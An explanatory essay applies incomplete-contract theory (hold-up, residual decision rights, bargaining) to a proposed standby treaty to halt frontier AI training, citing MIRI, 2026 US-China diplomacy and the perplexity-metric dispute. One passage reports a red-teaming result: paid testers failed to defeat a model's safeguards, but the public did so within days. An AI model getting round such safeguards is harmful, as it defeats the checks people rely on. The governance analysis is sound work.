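# Incomplete contracts and residual decision rights in a standby treaty to halt AI training

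## What a standby halt treaty is and why it would be incomplete

A standby halt treaty is an agreement that states would make in advance to stop training the most capable AI systems, with limits that take effect only once the parties activate it. No such treaty exists, though researchers have published draft agreements on halting AI. As with the ordinary contracts that economists study, the parties cannot foresee the crisis well enough to specify what each must do, so they will leave some terms open. A state whose cooperation the others need can then demand concessions in return for settling those terms during the emergency.

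### What the treaty would limit, and when

Frontier AI means the most advanced models under development at a given time. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a very large body of data. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not counting any further training by trial and error. On 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run lasts about 35 days.

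Proposals for a halt focus on computation because ideas and talent are hard to count, while 100,000 specialised chips fill a huge building and draw as much power as a small city. A treaty could set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which it restricts training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that favours a global halt, considers control of chips very promising for now because the supply chain is brittle. MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda, from April 2026, warns that this approach will lose much of its promise if the supply chain expands before anyone acts.

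The treaty would begin like any other, with signature and entry into force. A standby period would follow, which could last for years. AI training would not yet be limited during this period, but the parties would prepare for a halt. They might declare their data centres, test inspection methods and train inspectors. Activation would turn the standby obligations into binding limits on AI training. The parties would then settle whatever they had deferred, and developers would stop training runs that exceed the threshold.

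The parties can settle deferred terms before activation, while things are calm, but a term that was too hard to agree on at signing will probably still be hard a year later, so some terms will still be open on the day of activation. If developers may keep training while diplomats argue over the threshold, a two-week argument gives them time to complete 40% of the 35-day run above.

### Building the means to stop before deciding to stop

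*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), is the fullest statement of the idea of preparing a halt without yet ordering one. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. Its "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can go on without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades of research. A standby halt treaty would be the legal part of an Off Switch.

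Barnett and Scher want the world to use the switch eventually, since they expect uncontrolled superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. But their case for building it does not depend on that forecast, because they argue that people who disagree about whether to halt should still agree that humanity ought to be able to. MIRI adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, so a government that waits for consensus may be unable to act once consensus arrives. In MIRI's account, a disaster that governments recognise as a "warning shot" could lead to a short pause, which would give them time to arrange a stable long-term moratorium. MIRI thinks states might also have to act without such a warning.

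By July 2026 a version of this idea had support inside the AI companies. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and that the companies want the option of one. Experts told Nolan that the request went through governments because a company that slows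 down alone falls behind less cautious rivals, so each company wants an outside party that can verify that everyone has slowed.

So there is wider support for being able to halt than for halting, which creates a political opportunity for a standby treaty. But the signatures show only limited commitment, because signing required little of the signatories and does not bind their employers. Building the tools would be expensive, and the states that build first would have to spend the money before they knew what the others would do.

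### Where governments stand

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement.

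Even this modest arrangement is incomplete. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also used different names for its subject. The White House wrote of a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for all AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The difference hardly matters for a telephone line, but in a treaty that limits training, the choice of term would determine which systems the treaty covers.

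Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting of the year. They were warm in public, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they remained at odds over advanced AI chips, which the United States had restricted further that same week. Trump also warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026).

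The best-supported result of the meeting is narrow. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation begins, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne ran as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" has less support. The phrase comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned BigGo Finance article that cites an NBC interview with Trump, and it does not appear in the Reuters report. According to BigGo Finance, the leaders discussed superintelligence, and Trump said "we didn't get into the definition". The article interprets this as the definition of "minimum" in its body and of "superintelligence" in its summary. On either reading, the leaders left a key term to be defined later. Nothing they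 have announced so far limits AI training, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A hotel, a snowplough and the terms of the theory

A small contract can introduce the vocabulary economists use for agreements of this kind. Suppose that in summer the owner of a hotel at the end of a mountain road hires a contractor, who has the only plough in the valley, to clear ordinary snow. Both know that an avalanche could bury the road, but they cannot guess how much work clearing it would take, so they agree to discuss it if it happens.

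Their contract is incomplete: it does not settle what each must do in every situation that may arise. Because they knew about the gap and chose to leave it, the price of clearing an avalanche is a deferred term. (Contracts also have gaps that nobody noticed. Those make them incomplete too, but nobody deferred anything.)

In autumn the hotel owner spends $20,000 on food, fuel and staff for Christmas week. The money is wasted if guests cannot reach the hotel. Economists call such spending relationship-specific. The counterpart in a halt treaty is treaty-specific investment, meaning spending, disclosure or restraint that is worthwhile only if the treaty works.

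The avalanche blocks the road in December. Clearing it would cost the contractor $6,000, and an open road would bring the owner $50,000 from guests. If the two cannot agree, the default outcome is that the road stays blocked. Each side's disagreement payoff is what it gets under that outcome, and it is the least that side will accept in bargaining. Both payoffs are zero here, since the $20,000 cannot be recovered whether or not they agree. The surplus, the joint gain from agreeing, is $50,000 − $6,000 = $44,000.

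If they split it evenly, as simple bargaining models predict for two equally patient parties, the contractor charges $28,000, which covers the cost and leaves a profit of $22,000. The owner keeps the other $22,000 of the takings and, after the autumn's spending, ends up $2,000 ahead. If they had fixed a price of $8,000 in summer, the owner would have been $22,000 ahead. The contractor has used a later negotiation to capture part of the return on what the owner had already invested, which is called hold-up.

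An overcharge only transfers money between the two parties. The larger loss comes when the owner expects to be overcharged. If the preparations cost $25,000 instead, an owner who expects to pay $28,000 after an avalanche would lose $3,000 by opening if one happened. An owner who thinks an avalanche is likely will therefore close for Christmas, even though the two parties would have gained a combined $19,000 from opening.

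They could have dealt with this without pricing every possible avalanche, by agreeing that the owner decides what needs clearing and the contractor must clear it at cost plus a fixed margin. The owner would then hold the residual decision right, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open. Economists also call it the residual control right. With this protection, the owner could prepare for Christmas, but the contractor would have less reason to buy a heavier plough, because most of the benefit would go to the hotel. Giving one party the right protects that party's investment but leaves the other's exposed.

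The contractor also still has the keys to the plough. A court could award the owner damages in spring, but that would be too late to open the road by Christmas. In a halt, the equivalent of holding the keys is physical control, the practical ability to run, stop or withhold AI chips regardless of the treaty's terms.

In a standby treaty, the owner is any state that invests early, for instance by declaring where its chips are, opening data centres to inspectors or holding back a training run. The contractor is a pivotal state, one without which a halt fails or loses much of its value. This casts some doubt on the suggestion in MIRI's account of the short pause that the United States could pause at home first, and use that pause as leverage for a global one, if it were confident that other countries' AI did not yet pose a threat. The United States has this leverage as long as it can credibly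 threaten to resume. If it has already made most of the sacrifices that stopping requires, or if everyone can see that it is too frightened to start again, it is in the position of the hotel owner in December.

Applying this theory to an AI halt is an inference. Economists developed it to explain firms, for example why a company buys a supplier instead of signing a contract with it, and other scholars later extended it to treaties on other subjects, but nobody has observed states bargaining over an AI halt. The hotel example also differs from a halt in two ways. The hotel's owner can sue, while states seldom face a court that can compel them, which makes hold-up easier. But a pivotal state that believes the AI danger is real would suffer from its own delay, as the contractor would not, and that weakens its bargaining position. How much it weakens depends on what the state believes, and governments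 in an AI crisis may disagree about the danger far more than two neighbours disagree about a blocked road.

### The terms most likely to stay open

MIRI says that any agreement on a pause must make clear which activities it permits and prohibits, how the parties will verify compliance, and how they will handle violations. Specifying all of this years in advance would be difficult, and five terms seem especially likely to remain unspecified.

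- The training threshold. Suppose the parties write 10²⁶ FLOP into the text, and better algorithms then halve the computation needed for a given capability each year. After three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces what the parties meant to prevent, and it is perfectly legal. A threshold low enough to be safe against this would restrict much harmless work in the meantime.

- Permitted exceptions. MIRI expects many AI activities to continue during a long moratorium, such as narrow systems for biological and medical problems. Somebody will have to decide whether a particular model is narrow, and its developer will have every reason to say that it is.

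- The detail of inspection. Barnett and Scher list as open research questions which computing hardware governments would need to monitor after a halt begins, and how they could check that known hardware is not breaking it. The parties can't write a procedure that nobody has invented. Even with a good one, states will hesitate to promise access to buildings that may hold military or commercial secrets.

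- Cost sharing. A halt would leave expensive data centres partly idle, and someone has to pay the inspectors. The size of the bill depends on how much hardware exists on the day of activation and on who owns it, and the parties know neither when they sign.

- The conditions for ending the halt. "Justified confidence" that AI development can safely resume is a reasonable aim, but it does not supply a test, and the science that might supply one is what the halt is supposed to make time for. A state that expects to lead once training resumes will probably find the evidence of safety convincing sooner than a state that expects to trail.

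## When it pays to leave a term open

Those five terms would stay open for different reasons. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists the three reasons economists usually give for a gap in a contract. The parties may be unable to foresee what events will occur or what actions will be possible. They may foresee the events but find them too numerous to describe at a reasonable cost. Or they may doubt that a court could understand the terms and check the facts, in which case writing the terms down achieves little.

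A halt treaty would have all of these problems. The parties cannot yet foresee how inspection will work. The difficulty with permitted exceptions is mostly the work of writing them down, because diplomats could list every kind of medical or scientific model, but the list would be very long and soon out of date. The conditions for ending a halt would be hard to enforce, because somebody has to establish that they have been met. Tirole notes that judges of ordinary contracts may put in too little effort, lack the background to follow the case, or prefer their own principles to the wording. States mostly do without judges, so each would decide for itself whether its rivals had met the terms. Precise wording is therefore worth less to states than to two companies.

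Tirole also objects to the word "unforeseen". Economists' models assume that the parties choose the contract with the best expected payoff, which requires some idea of the possible payoffs. Such parties may be unable to describe a future event in advance, but they can still foresee how it might affect their payoffs. Governments setting a training threshold are in much the same position. They don't know which new algorithm will make a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP obsolete, but they can expect that one will, and they can guess roughly how much harm an obsolete limit would do.

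### Rigid terms and discretion

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, derive incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. In their model, the parties can reduce this cost by accepting rigidity, where obligations do not vary enough with outside circumstances. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is rigid because it does not change as algorithms improve. The parties can also accept discretion, where the contract does not describe their behaviour in enough detail. A promise not to train "dangerous" systems leaves a great deal of discretion.

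Parties have good reason to want to write fewer limits into a treaty. Suppose the right limit depends on which of six kinds of system a developer is training, which of five levels algorithmic efficiency has reached, and which of three levels of alarm governments have declared. A treaty that covered every combination would need 90 limits, while a rigid treaty would need only one.

The parties could also wait to see which combination arises and write a limit for that one. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, study parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign a new contract at any time, at a cost proportional to its detail. They must choose between contingent contracting, which describes many situations in advance, and spot contracting, which deals with each situation as it arises. A deferred term in a halt treaty is a spot contract that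 the parties plan to write during the crisis.

*Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2006) applies the idea to governments. In the model, a large importing country gains by taxing imports, because the tax reduces its demand and so lowers the world price. It can get a similar effect from domestic taxes and subsidies. An ideal agreement would restrain all these instruments while still letting a government tax goods that do harm at home, such as polluting ones. But the cost of an agreement rises with the number of policies and contingencies it covers. When that cost is zero, the best agreement is complete. As the cost rises, the best agreement becomes more rigid, more discretionary or both, until it is better to have none.

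Horn and colleagues argue that negotiating costs are not trivial, even beside the gains from world trade. They point out that the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization took about eight years to negotiate and fills some 24,000 pages, yet everyone still regards it as extremely incomplete. Governments had by then spent more than 50 years trying to limit subsidies without managing to define a subsidy concisely.

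Their results suggest that rigidity does little harm when there is little uncertainty, and that discretion does little harm when the policy a government remains free to choose is a poor substitute for the one the agreement restrains, and when the country has too little market power to gain much by cheating. The model is only about trade, but applied to AI it suggests that a treaty can safely leave more discretion to a state with few chips. It also suggests that restraining only one input is risky. If a treaty limits computation but not research on algorithms, developers will move their effort to algorithms.

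Horn and colleagues also explain why trade agreements set maximum tariffs instead of exact ones. A ceiling is rigid, but governments can still go lower when circumstances change. A training threshold works the same way, since a state that discovers a new danger can always train less. They also find that it can be best to allow higher tariffs when import demand surges, because governments are then most tempted to cheat by other means. In a halt, however, the temptation to cheat would probably be greatest when AI systems are most valuable, which may also be when they are most dangerous. A similar escape clause could therefore relax the limit when the danger is greatest.

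### Why lasting terms are harder to agree

Writing a term into a treaty means bargaining over it, and how hard states bargain depends on how long the term will last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, a deal is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Political scientists had long held that such states cooperate more readily, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon points out that they must first choose the deal. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and states disagree about which is best. The longer the chosen terms will bind, the more a state gains by holding out for better ones.

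For example, suppose a state's preferred version of the cost-sharing term is worth 1 unit a year more to it than its rival's preferred version, and that it would lose 6 units from the delay if it held out. If the term will last three years, the state would gain only 3 units, so holding out is not worthwhile. If the term will last 20 years, the state would gain 20 units (ignoring any discount for later years) and will hold out. Its rival can do the same calculation, so both wait.

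One reason to defer a term is that it leaves a state less to fight over at signing. But if the parties then settle the term permanently during the crisis, they have only moved the fight to a worse time. A temporary term, such as one that lapses after two years, lowers the stakes both at signing and during the crisis. Fearon tests the argument only briefly, mainly on the arms competition of the early Cold War, so it is better treated as logic than as a measured effect.

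### A rule for deferring

Leaving a term open makes sense when fixing it would cost more. Let p be the chance that a term fixed now proves wrong, L the joint loss if it does, w the cost of writing it now, and H the joint loss from bargaining over it later. Fixing the term costs pL + w on average and deferring it costs H, so the parties should defer if

pL + w > H.

All three losses are joint losses in the same unit, say billions of dollars. A payment from one state to another does not count because it is only a transfer, like the contractor's overcharge in the hotel example. H includes the cost of delay, the risk that bargaining fails, and the value of preparations that states skip because they expect to be held up.

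Besides salaries and delay, w includes the effort of thinking contingencies through and the trouble a clause can cause outside the situation it was written for. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models the effort, some of which is wasted because each party is only looking for an advantage over the other. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, describes work by Oliver Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka in which the parties deliberately leave gaps because a clause about one situation becomes a reference point when they argue about another. For example, if a treaty exempts models that design medicines, a developer whose model designs industrial chemicals will ask for the same exemption.

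Here is the rule applied to two terms, with invented numbers.

| | Training threshold | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a term fixed now proves wrong (p) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss if it does (L) | 50 | 40 |
| Cost of writing it now (w) | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of fixing it now (pL + w) | 35 | 14 |
| Loss from bargaining later (H) | 20 | 35 |
| Better choice | Defer | Fix now |

A threshold is easy to write because it is a single number, but it will probably be wrong within a few years. It would be worth setting in advance only if the parties thought the chance of error was below 30%. "Access" means inspectors' right to enter data centres after activation, not the procedure they follow inside. States would argue hard over that right, but the need for it does not depend on which algorithms people invent. It would also be terrible to bargain over in a crisis, because no state can tell whether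 the others have stopped training until inspectors get in.

The rule treats activation as certain, but the parties incur w when they sign and suffer the other losses only if the treaty is activated. If the chance of activation is q, they should defer when qpL + w exceeds qH. With q at 25%, the expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11 from fixing the access term and 8.75 from deferring it, so deferring is better. Fixing the term becomes better once q rises above about 32%. So a government that thinks a halt is unlikely will want to defer some terms that a government that thinks it more likely would settle at once, even if the two agree on every other number.

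I would not read much into any single figure, of course: nobody has estimated these quantities for a halt.

### When the parties can reopen a fixed term

The parties can often renegotiate a term that proves wrong, a possibility the analysis has so far left out. If renegotiating causes a joint loss of R, they will do it whenever R is smaller than L, and the expected loss from setting the term in advance then falls from pL + w to pR + w.

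This can reverse the conclusion that the threshold should be left open. If reopening the number costs 20, the same as bargaining over an open term, then fixing it now has an expected cost of only 0.6 × 20 + 5 = 17. The parties gain because there is a 40% chance that the number turns out to be fine and they don't have to bargain. Fixing the threshold now is better than deferring it as long as R, the cost of reopening, is below 25.

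R could easily be higher than that. For example, better algorithms might let a developer produce a forbidden capability in a training run below the threshold. The state that hosts the developer would benefit from the outdated threshold and could refuse to change it. The other states would then have to offer it something in return for its consent or accept the loss.

Renegotiation also makes sound terms less secure. Fearon distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from attempts to renegotiate an existing arrangement, in which a state threatens to stop cooperating unless the others adjust the terms. A pivotal state could make this threat about inspectors' access even if the access clause were sound. If reopening the clause costs 35 and the state is certain to do it, the parties bear the full cost of crisis bargaining and waste the 10 they spent writing the clause. With these numbers, fixing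 access early is worthwhile only if the parties expect the chance that a state reopens a sound clause to be below about 68%.

### Could a clever mechanism fill the gap?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenge the idea that contracts are incomplete because of events the parties can't describe in advance. They argue from an assumption economists' models already make, that the parties can attach probabilities to their possible future payoffs. Such parties can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. In the models economists usually study, they then do as well as if they could have described every event in advance. Economists call this the irrelevance theorem.

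The parties still need a reason to fill in the details honestly. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) sets out an example from Hart and Moore. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but no court can tell, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. The buyer announces a value. A buyer who announces 14 pays 14. If the buyer announces 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer buys it, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer declines, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

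Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer lies. If the seller challenges, the buyer will take the good at 6, because that yields 8 and the coin toss is worth only 7. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging, against 10 by staying quiet. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, the buyer prefers the coin toss, worth 5, to buying at 6, which yields only 4. A seller who challenged an honest buyer would end up with 5 − 9 = −4 instead of 10. So the buyer tells the truth and the seller never challenges.

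In a halt treaty, a state might declare whether its new model is as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent. A rival could challenge the declaration but would risk a heavy fine. The treaty would not need to describe the model in advance.

One reply is that the parties can abandon the mechanism and renegotiate. Tirole gives the example of a research unit that may produce an innovation for a user. Suppose the innovation is worth 100, and the contract requires the user to pay 80 if it accepts the innovation and nothing if it refuses. The user can refuse, pretending the innovation is useless, and then offer to negotiate. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the user pays 50, the same as with no contract.

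Segal (1999) reached a similar result for a buyer and a seller who will want to trade only one of many possible goods but do not yet know which. According to Tirole, a contract achieves the ideal outcome if the parties cannot renegotiate, but if they can, and there are many goods, it does barely better than no contract. In *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, Hart and Moore (1998; journal version 1999) answer Maskin and Tirole with a simpler model that leads to the same conclusion.

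Maskin and Tirole anticipated part of this. They argue that fully rational parties should be able to find a way to commit not to renegotiate, and they show that the theorem survives renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse and some further assumptions hold. Tirole adds that a court willing to enforce a contract could also enforce its ban on renegotiation. That is a reasonable answer for companies, but it does not help states much, because they cannot credibly promise never to renegotiate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent.

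Aghion and colleagues raise a different objection to the mechanism. It works when both parties know the value of the good and each knows that the other knows. But suppose each has only a very accurate signal of the value, and the buyer's is more accurate. A buyer with a high signal announces 10. If the seller expects buyers to be honest, the seller concludes that the buyer saw a low signal, trusts that signal over their own, and does not challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays 10 for a good that is probably worth 14. Always telling the truth therefore cannot be a stable pattern for the buyer, however small the doubt about the value.

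*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, responds that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and therefore studies a narrower class of doubts. The doubts in an AI crisis would be harder to handle, because the developer's government would know more about the model than its rivals would, and perhaps none of them would know how dangerous it was. The mechanism would also need an outside body able to collect very large fines from great powers.

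The theorem is still useful for a narrower purpose. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, claims only that the parties should not care that they cannot describe future states. Other obstacles to a full contract may remain. Ignorance of future algorithms is therefore not by itself a good reason for a treaty's drafters to leave a term open. They can write down the outcome they want to prevent and leave the technical description for later. The hard part is agreeing later on whether a particular model fits.

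### Finke's deferred exit

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes a treaty that defers the last of the five terms, the conditions for ending a halt. The treaty would cap the computation used in training from the start. During the first five years, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap, which would need the parties' agreement. If they could not agree by the end of that period, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

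The model for this is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members were too unsure of the right measures to commit to any, so they agreed to do research first. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did, Finke puts the limits first, followed by research on how to lift them. The parties would also learn how safety research fares under the limits, which they could not know beforehand.

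The case for deferral here rests on a high p, and Finke gives a good example of how a sensible condition can fail. A developer paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised the cap on the basis of the first result would have relied on a defence that soon failed. Finke surveys several other candidate conditions, including mathematical proofs of safety and a full account of the concepts a model uses internally, and recommends none of them.

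If p is 0.8, L is 50 and w is 10, fixing the conditions now costs 50, so deferring them is better unless later bargaining would be extremely costly. For most of the five years it would not be, because the cap stays in place while the parties bargain. This is a large advantage over leaving the training threshold open, since developers may then keep training during the bargaining. The advantage shrinks near the end of the fifth year, because a state that wants to resume training can refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke's design would be safer if the parties bargained well before then.

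### The dispute over perplexity

What to measure is also open, and two leading AI companies disagreed about it publicly in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

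Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the broader idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants safeguards in place before each step up.

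Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach the model to solve science problems and write code. The loss figure doesn't include gains from this second stage, so a company held to a limit on loss could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

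Horn and colleagues found the same substitution problem in trade, where governments that agree to limit tariffs can use domestic subsidies instead, much as developers under a limit on loss can turn to reinforcement learning. But a limit on computation has the same weakness and also misses efficiency gains in pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, which evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but for this reason calls it "directionally much better than just compute".

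In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computation. Because experts disagree so widely, a metric chosen now is likely to prove wrong, so the expected cost of fixing one is high. If p is 0.7, L is 50 and w is 15, fixing the metric costs pL + w = 50. If H is 30, leaving the term open costs less, and the parties should defer.

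That answer assumes they cannot easily change the metric later. If they can replace it for less than about 21, they should pick one now. Companies that set their own voluntary limits are probably in that position, since they can revise a limit in weeks and already know their own loss figures. They have good reason to start with perplexity and correct it as they learn. States would have to renegotiate a treaty, and they would need access to each other's models and an agreed body of test text before they could check any numbers. It makes more sense for them to write down what the limit is meant to prevent and leave the metric open.

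## How a missing term gives a state bargaining power in a crisis

The case for deferring a term depends on H, the joint loss from bargaining over it later. Some of this loss arises during the bargaining, and some arises years earlier, when the parties decide how much to prepare. Economists analyzed the two kinds of loss separately.

### Printing presses and coal mines

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the only other customer there would pay at most $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its offer to just over $3,500 and still keep the press, gaining almost $2,000 a day, even if many printers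 competed for the job at the start.

The printer can do the same thing to the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press by tonight will lose a great deal if this one stops, so the printer can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. As with the hotel's blocked road, a court would be too slow to help. Klein and colleagues use this urgency to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can be printed later and by presses all over the country. Activating a halt in a crisis is much more like printing a newspaper than printing a book.

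Oliver Williamson had been working on the same problem since 1971. His Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how many competing partners become a few once someone makes an investment that has no good alternative use. Only a few states can train frontier AI, so a halt treaty would have few parties from the beginning. Dependence would still grow, because a state that spends five years designing inspections around a rival's data centres can't use that work on anything else.

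Williamson thinks that most people do what they say most of the time, and that the parties to a contract usually absorb small surprises. He expects gaps in the contract to cause trouble when a rare and large disturbance hits parties who depend on each other, because the stakes may then be high enough for one of them to stop cooperating. An AI emergency would be such a disturbance, so good behaviour during the standby period may not predict good behaviour after activation.

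Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, showed that hold-up does damage even if later bargaining goes perfectly. In their model, two managers sign a contract and then make investments that no contract can describe. Once circumstances are clear, they bargain over the production decisions the contract left open. Both know everything relevant and renegotiation is free, so they always reach the efficient decision. But each manager invested knowing that the other would take part of the return, so the investments are inefficient.

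Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates this with a power plant beside a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal. A plant owner who expects something like this may instead build at an equal distance from several mines, even though transporting the coal then costs more.

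Hart contrasts this with Williamson, whose work mostly deals with losses in the later bargaining. A halt treaty would probably have both problems. Free renegotiation between parties with the same information is a convenient assumption for two companies, but it describes governments in an emergency poorly.

### Why each side gets half the surplus

Working out how much a state can capture requires a theory of how bargaining ends. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) provides the usual one, based on four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not accept a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it after some of the other deals are removed. The units in which each side measures its own benefit should make no difference.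 The only settlement that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

When the parties can pay each other, the surplus S is a fixed sum to divide. If one side gains x, the other gains S − x, and the product x(S − x) is largest when x = S/2. So each side receives

disagreement payoff + S/2.

*The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) describes a less abstract way to reach the same answer. Suppose a coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The winner offers the other side just enough to accept and keeps the whole surplus, so before the toss each side expects half of it. Schmitz adds that economists have no accepted theory of which bargaining game people will play.

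Nash's even split assumes that the two sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences, and that they have something like money to trade. In his example of two people who can only barter, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Governments could pay each other partly in cash, but also in tariff cuts, chip exports or other concessions that one side may value more than the other, so an even split is only a rough guide for them.

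### Two states and one open term

Suppose two states have signed a standby treaty without settling how to share the costs, and a crisis arrives. A halt is worth 100 to state A and 60 to state B. If they fail to agree, training continues, and A gets 20 and B gets 40. (A treaty could specify a different default outcome, which would change these two numbers.)

The halt is worth 160 in total and disagreement is worth 60, so the surplus is 100. If they split it equally, A ends up with 20 + 50 = 70 and B with 40 + 50 = 90, which requires A to pay B 30.

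B would gain from the halt even if A paid nothing, since 60 is more than 40. It still collects 30 because the treaty has no term on payment and A has more to lose from a refusal. If the treaty had ruled out payments between the two states, and B could not reopen that term, A would have kept the full 100.

Earlier, during the standby period, A can spend 30 on verification, such as equipment and trained inspectors, which would raise the value of a halt to A from 100 to 150. The equipment is useless without a halt, so A's disagreement payoff stays at 20.

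| | A does not invest | A invests 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total value of the halt | 160 | 210 |
| Surplus | 100 | 150 |
| A's payment to B | 30 | 55 |
| A's result before its investment cost | 70 | 95 |
| A's result after its investment cost | 70 | 65 |
| B's result | 90 | 115 |
| Joint result | 160 | 180 |

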